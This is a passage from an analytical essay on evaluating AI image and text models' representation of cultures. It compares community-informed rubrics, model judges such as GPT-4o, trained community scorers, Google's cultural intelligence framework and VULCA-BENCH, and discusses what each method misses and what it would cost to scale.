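Agreement of 78% to 88% is weak evidence that GPT-4o judges well, because the generators drew so few acceptable pictures that rejecting every one would have equalled or beaten GPT-4o on five of the six objects. For the notetaker, GPT-4o passed about ten pictures and the researcher passed four, but only two or three pictures were passed by both. A company that used GPT-4o as a filter would therefore have shown its users mostly unacceptable pictures of the notetaker.

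The criterion about braille cells accounts for much of this. The researcher found valid braille in 10% of the pictures and GPT-4o found it in 66%. A blind person could not read the dots unless they were arranged correctly, though a sighted viewer might not care. Across all six objects, GPT-4o agreed with the researcher more than 80% of the time on 44% of the 48 criteria, and less than half the time on 10%. It did worst on shapes, layouts and materials. Newer models can probably see the dots better, but neither people nor models can easily tell from a photograph whether a drum is made of jackwood.

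The rubrics were more useful for diagnosis, because a developer can act on a list of failed criteria more easily than on a low score. The researcher passed 40% of the notetakers drawn by GPT-Image-1, the newest generator, and every one that failed had invalid braille. None of the other four generators produced an acceptable notetaker.

### What a written rubric leaves out

*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* reports that a colleague who had not worked with the participants also applied the rubrics. The two raters reached the same final verdict on 88% of the notetaker images but only 64% of the guide cane images. They agreed on only 58% of the saree images about whether the saree met the criterion that it must not have heavy embellishment. The researcher who had run the workshop remembered that participants liked decoration woven into the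 golden border and objected to more elsewhere, while the colleague took the rule to mean no embellishment at all.

Some of the participants' knowledge was lost when a person wrote it down as a rubric, before any machine was involved. For canes, GPT-4o agreed with the rubric's author more often (84%) than the author's human colleague did. Clearer wording and example pictures would recover some of that knowledge.

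The researchers deliberately left other criteria out of the rubrics. Participants disagreed about whether a cane with red tape was a good representation, so the rubric doesn't mention tape. Blind participants consistently preferred pictures with a braille keyboard, partly because they wanted more public investment in accessible technology, but the rubric also accepts an ordinary keyboard. Participants disagreed about 13% of the boat pictures and 63% of the board game pictures, but each rubric gives only one verdict per picture. The researchers acknowledge that dropping contested criteria risks repeating the dominant view within a community.

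The rubrics matched the participants' majority verdicts for more than 80% of the pictures. However, the researchers had derived the rubrics from these same pictures, so the match shows that the rubrics summarised the discussions well, not that they would predict people's views of new pictures.

All nine criteria for the notetaker describe visible features, so the judge's task is thin, although people with thick knowledge chose the features. The rubrics also cover each object on its own, so a picture of an accurate cane held by someone who looks helpless could still pass. If manufacturers change the shape of notetakers, the rubric will reject accurate pictures until somebody revises it.

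### Ratings instead of rules

A written criterion also misses reactions that people cannot put into words. The three disability organisations in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* tried a method that doesn't depend on words. Each built a library of 400 photographs of its own community, sorted under three to five themes of its choosing, such as education. The researchers took 100 descriptions from each library and used three image generators to make a picture from each description. Each community's scoring model learned from its leader's ratings of these pictures, roughly 300 per community.

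The leaders gave each picture one overall rating because they could not consistently separate how it represented the community from how well it was drawn. They also found it hard to choose the better of two pictures that had different faults. This suggests that "representation" may be hard to divide into separate criteria, though the leaders may have considered picture quality part of respect.

Before training, the same model's scores barely correlated with the leaders' ratings (−0.05, −0.06 and 0.00), so its later success came almost entirely from training on those ratings. It needed about 300 ratings, and the scorer for one community that provided fewer was unreliable.

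The leader of the blind organisation in Kenya rated some pictures twice, and the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.54. This inconsistency limits how well any model could learn to predict the ratings. A trained scorer also outputs only a score, so a developer would learn that a picture had scored 2 out of 5 but not that its braille was unreadable. Nor do the scores show any disagreements among the members whom the leader consulted.

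### One framework for every culture

In *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) want a general structure that covers all cultures. The 19 authors work at Google and include Rida Qadri, who led the paper on thick evaluations. They divide cultural intelligence into three capabilities.

Sensing means recognising whether a request depends on culture, as a question about a typical breakfast does, unlike one about the boiling point of water. Scoping means working out which culture is relevant. Someone who writes "flat" for a home is probably British, but may be connecting from the United States, and the model has to weigh the two clues or ask. Fluency means answering well, which Dev and colleagues split into accurate knowledge, enough variety, and the right tone for the situation. Asked about breakfast in India, a fluent model would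 mention *parathas* in the north and *idli* or *dosa* in the south.

The paper lists 11 example indicators for these capabilities, such as avoiding stereotypes. Some depend on facts that a database could hold, and others on people's perceptions. Dev and colleagues propose collecting the facts from three sources. Public databases such as Wikidata are broad but have gaps. Language models can fill some of those gaps but also make things up, so local experts have to check their answers. Communities can describe customs that nobody has put online.

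Dev and colleagues call human ratings the gold standard for measuring perceptions and model judges a cheaper compromise, and they warn that using AI to evaluate AI is circular. They also argue against one overall score. Developers would instead combine the indicators that matter for their product, and could report, for example, the expected number of errors per thousand requests.

Dev and colleagues write that combining the two kinds of indicator can produce a "thick evaluation". Qadri and colleagues used the phrase more strictly, for evaluations in which the people depicted supply their own categories. In the Google framework, researchers drew up the categories from existing benchmarks, academic theory and lists that they expanded with a language model, then revised them among themselves. Communities mainly supply facts and ratings. Several of the example answers also return to the country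 as the unit, for instance by recommending direct disagreement with a Dutch boss and indirect disagreement with a Japanese one.

This design closely fits Tsing's definition of scalability. Dev and colleagues say that a developer can add a new place by updating the database, without rebuilding the rest. The design can therefore keep up with changing customs more easily than a fixed set of questions can. But it works only if the framework already has indicators for what people in the new place care about. Developers can add more, but they decide whether a complaint deserves a new indicator.

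They would also decide which norms a model should follow. Dev and colleagues say that a test that rewards following local custom could reinforce oppression, and that a database of explicit norms lets developers override harmful ones. Community judgement can indeed be unjust to people inside the community, but the paper leaves open who would decide that a norm is harmful. The paper is a plan and reports no scores for any model.

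### Eight traditions on one template

*VULCA-BENCH* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a test that combines a shared structure with local categories. It pairs each of 7,410 artworks from eight traditions with a specialist's critique, and models write their own critiques. Every tradition has the same five layers: what is visible, technique, symbolism, history and philosophy. In a Chinese ink painting, a model might recognise the plum blossoms and the ink wash, but miss that the blossoms stand for resilience or that the painting has *qiyun*, usually translated as "spirit resonance".

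Within the layers, each tradition has 25 to 30 dimensions of its own, 225 in all. The Indian ones draw on *rasa*, a theory of aesthetic emotion, and the Japanese ones on *wabi-sabi*. If $D_k$ is the set of dimensions for tradition $k$, and $D_k^c$ is the set that a critique $c$ mentions, the score is

$$\text{DCR}(c,k) = \frac{|D_k^c|}{|D_k|}$$

If a critique of a Chinese painting mentions 21 of the 30 Chinese dimensions, it scores 0.7. A program finds the mentions by searching for keywords and their synonyms.

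The five models that Yu and colleagues tested scored between 78 and 89 out of 100 on the visible and technical layers, and between 41 and 58 on the other three. This gap is probably a real weakness in the models, but the specialists' critiques also show a drop, though a smaller one, from at least 93% to between 70% and 89%. Part of the models' gap therefore arises because even experts don't discuss everything.

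Local categories are preserved better here than in most cultural benchmarks, because the scoring uses each tradition's own vocabulary. But the score only measures whether a model mentions an idea, which it can do without understanding it. Yu and colleagues found that models often cite *qiyun* without explaining where it appears in the painting, and a keyword search can reward such answers. They checked the keyword matches and found 78% of them correct. They describe the score as a coarse diagnostic that should not be used to rank models, and have developed a separate method that uses model judges.

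Yu and colleagues took the shared template's five layers from Erwin Panofsky, whose method they also treat as the standard one for Western art. They argue that using the same layers and quality rules everywhere reduces Western bias, and they report that difficulty rises from layer to layer in much the same way in every tradition. This pattern could mean that the layers suit all the traditions, or that critics who follow the same instructions write similar critiques. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether scores are comparable across cultures.

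The judges were also scholars rather than ordinary community members. One to three specialists wrote the critiques for each tradition, and one of the eight "traditions" is the Hermitage Museum's collection. Relying on specialists suits art history better than everyday life, where no specialist can speak for everyone who wears a saree.

### Many small studies

Researchers can also repeat a small study in many places and keep the results separate. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), people from five African communities each judged 40 AI-generated stories about their own community. The researchers then held three focus groups in each community. The first began with stories people broadly agreed on, so that participants could develop a shared vocabulary before moving on to harder cases. The procedure was the same everywhere, but each community could describe faults in its own terms.

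*Back to the Communities* also shares a procedure. Evaluators score several pictures for each prompt and record their emotional reactions, then discuss how the pictures represent their culture and how their own backgrounds affected their judgement. Bhagat and colleagues started with discussion and then moved to counting, which is probably better when a developer wants to know how common a fault is.

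Separate results are harder to use for decisions. Suppose that a company tests each new model in 50 communities and stops the release if ratings fall significantly in any of them. This would have caught the fall in Kashmiri approval in the earlier example. But if each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

Almost every harmless update would fail. The company could instead treat a drop in a community's score as a reason to ask that community again. This would keep the scores separate and cost much less than repeating all 50 studies.

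Consulting communities would be easier if each place had a lasting organisation to ask. The disability organisations come close, because they have members to consult, a photograph library and a leader who can speak for them. Government bodies can help too, as Singapore's media authority did with the 2025 expert review of models across Asia. A lasting organisation can update its views and refuse to take part if developers ignore them. But it can also come to represent its most active members more than everyone else.

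A language model could conduct some of the interviews, so organisers could hold many at once and in many languages. It could ask people what was missing from a picture and follow up on their answers. But individual interviews would lose the group discussion that changed people's minds in the South Asian workshops. In the study of rubrics, the Indian facilitators came from the states whose objects they discussed, and the researchers relied on what they remembered from the workshops to interpret the rules. A company that ran AI interviews would need to publish the questions and results so that interviewees could say whether the summary was fair.

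### The communities that nobody evaluates

One objection to staying small is that most communities would never get an evaluation. The paper on the community rubrics accepts this, and says its method is not feasible for companies with general-purpose models, which have to consider thousands of communities and a huge range of content.

Money is only part of the reason. The four Indian workshops took 34 hours of participants' time, or 8.5 hours per object. At that rate, ten objects in each of 5,000 communities would take 425,000 hours and cost about $32 million at the $75 an hour that STELA paid. A leading AI company could afford that, but it would be much harder to find people to run 50,000 workshops, since each of them should know the community well.

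The shortage of such people also affects who gets studied. The researchers chose blind people in Britain and residents of two Indian states because members of their own team belonged to those groups. If every team does the same, communities with no members in research will be studied last, though models probably represent them worst. A crude test of a hundred countries at least includes some of these communities, and thin tests such as *DIG In* have found gaps between regions.

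The critics' best reply is that large tests cover less than they seem to. Orlowski and colleagues compare culture to a fractal, a shape that shows new detail however closely one looks. They conclude that nobody can cover all of it and developers should choose limited targets, such as Vietnamese family dynamics. Bagheri Nezhad's *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) reviews more than 50 papers and finds that covering a language often does not mean covering its culture. Translated tests can keep the assumptions of their English originals, and model rankings can change when researchers score only the culturally sensitive questions. One reviewed study found automatically translated data inadequate for testing models' knowledge of Danish culture, even though Danish speakers are a small, wealthy and well-studied group.

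This reply shows that adding a country to a benchmark is not the same as evaluating its culture, but it does not show that a rough test is worse than nothing. Flux.1, one of the five image generators, drew no acceptable picture of any of the six objects, and a fairly crude test could probably have detected that.

A quick test can also help decide where to hold workshops. The community rubrics paper suggests having a model write a rubric and asking a few community members to check it. If they find little wrong, as with the saree, a full workshop may not be necessary. If they find serious mistakes, as with the notetaker, it probably is. The check has to involve people from the community, because a sighted reviewer could easily have approved a notetaker with a screen. The check would reduce the work in each place from several hours of discussion to perhaps one, but a developer would still need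 to know someone there to ask.
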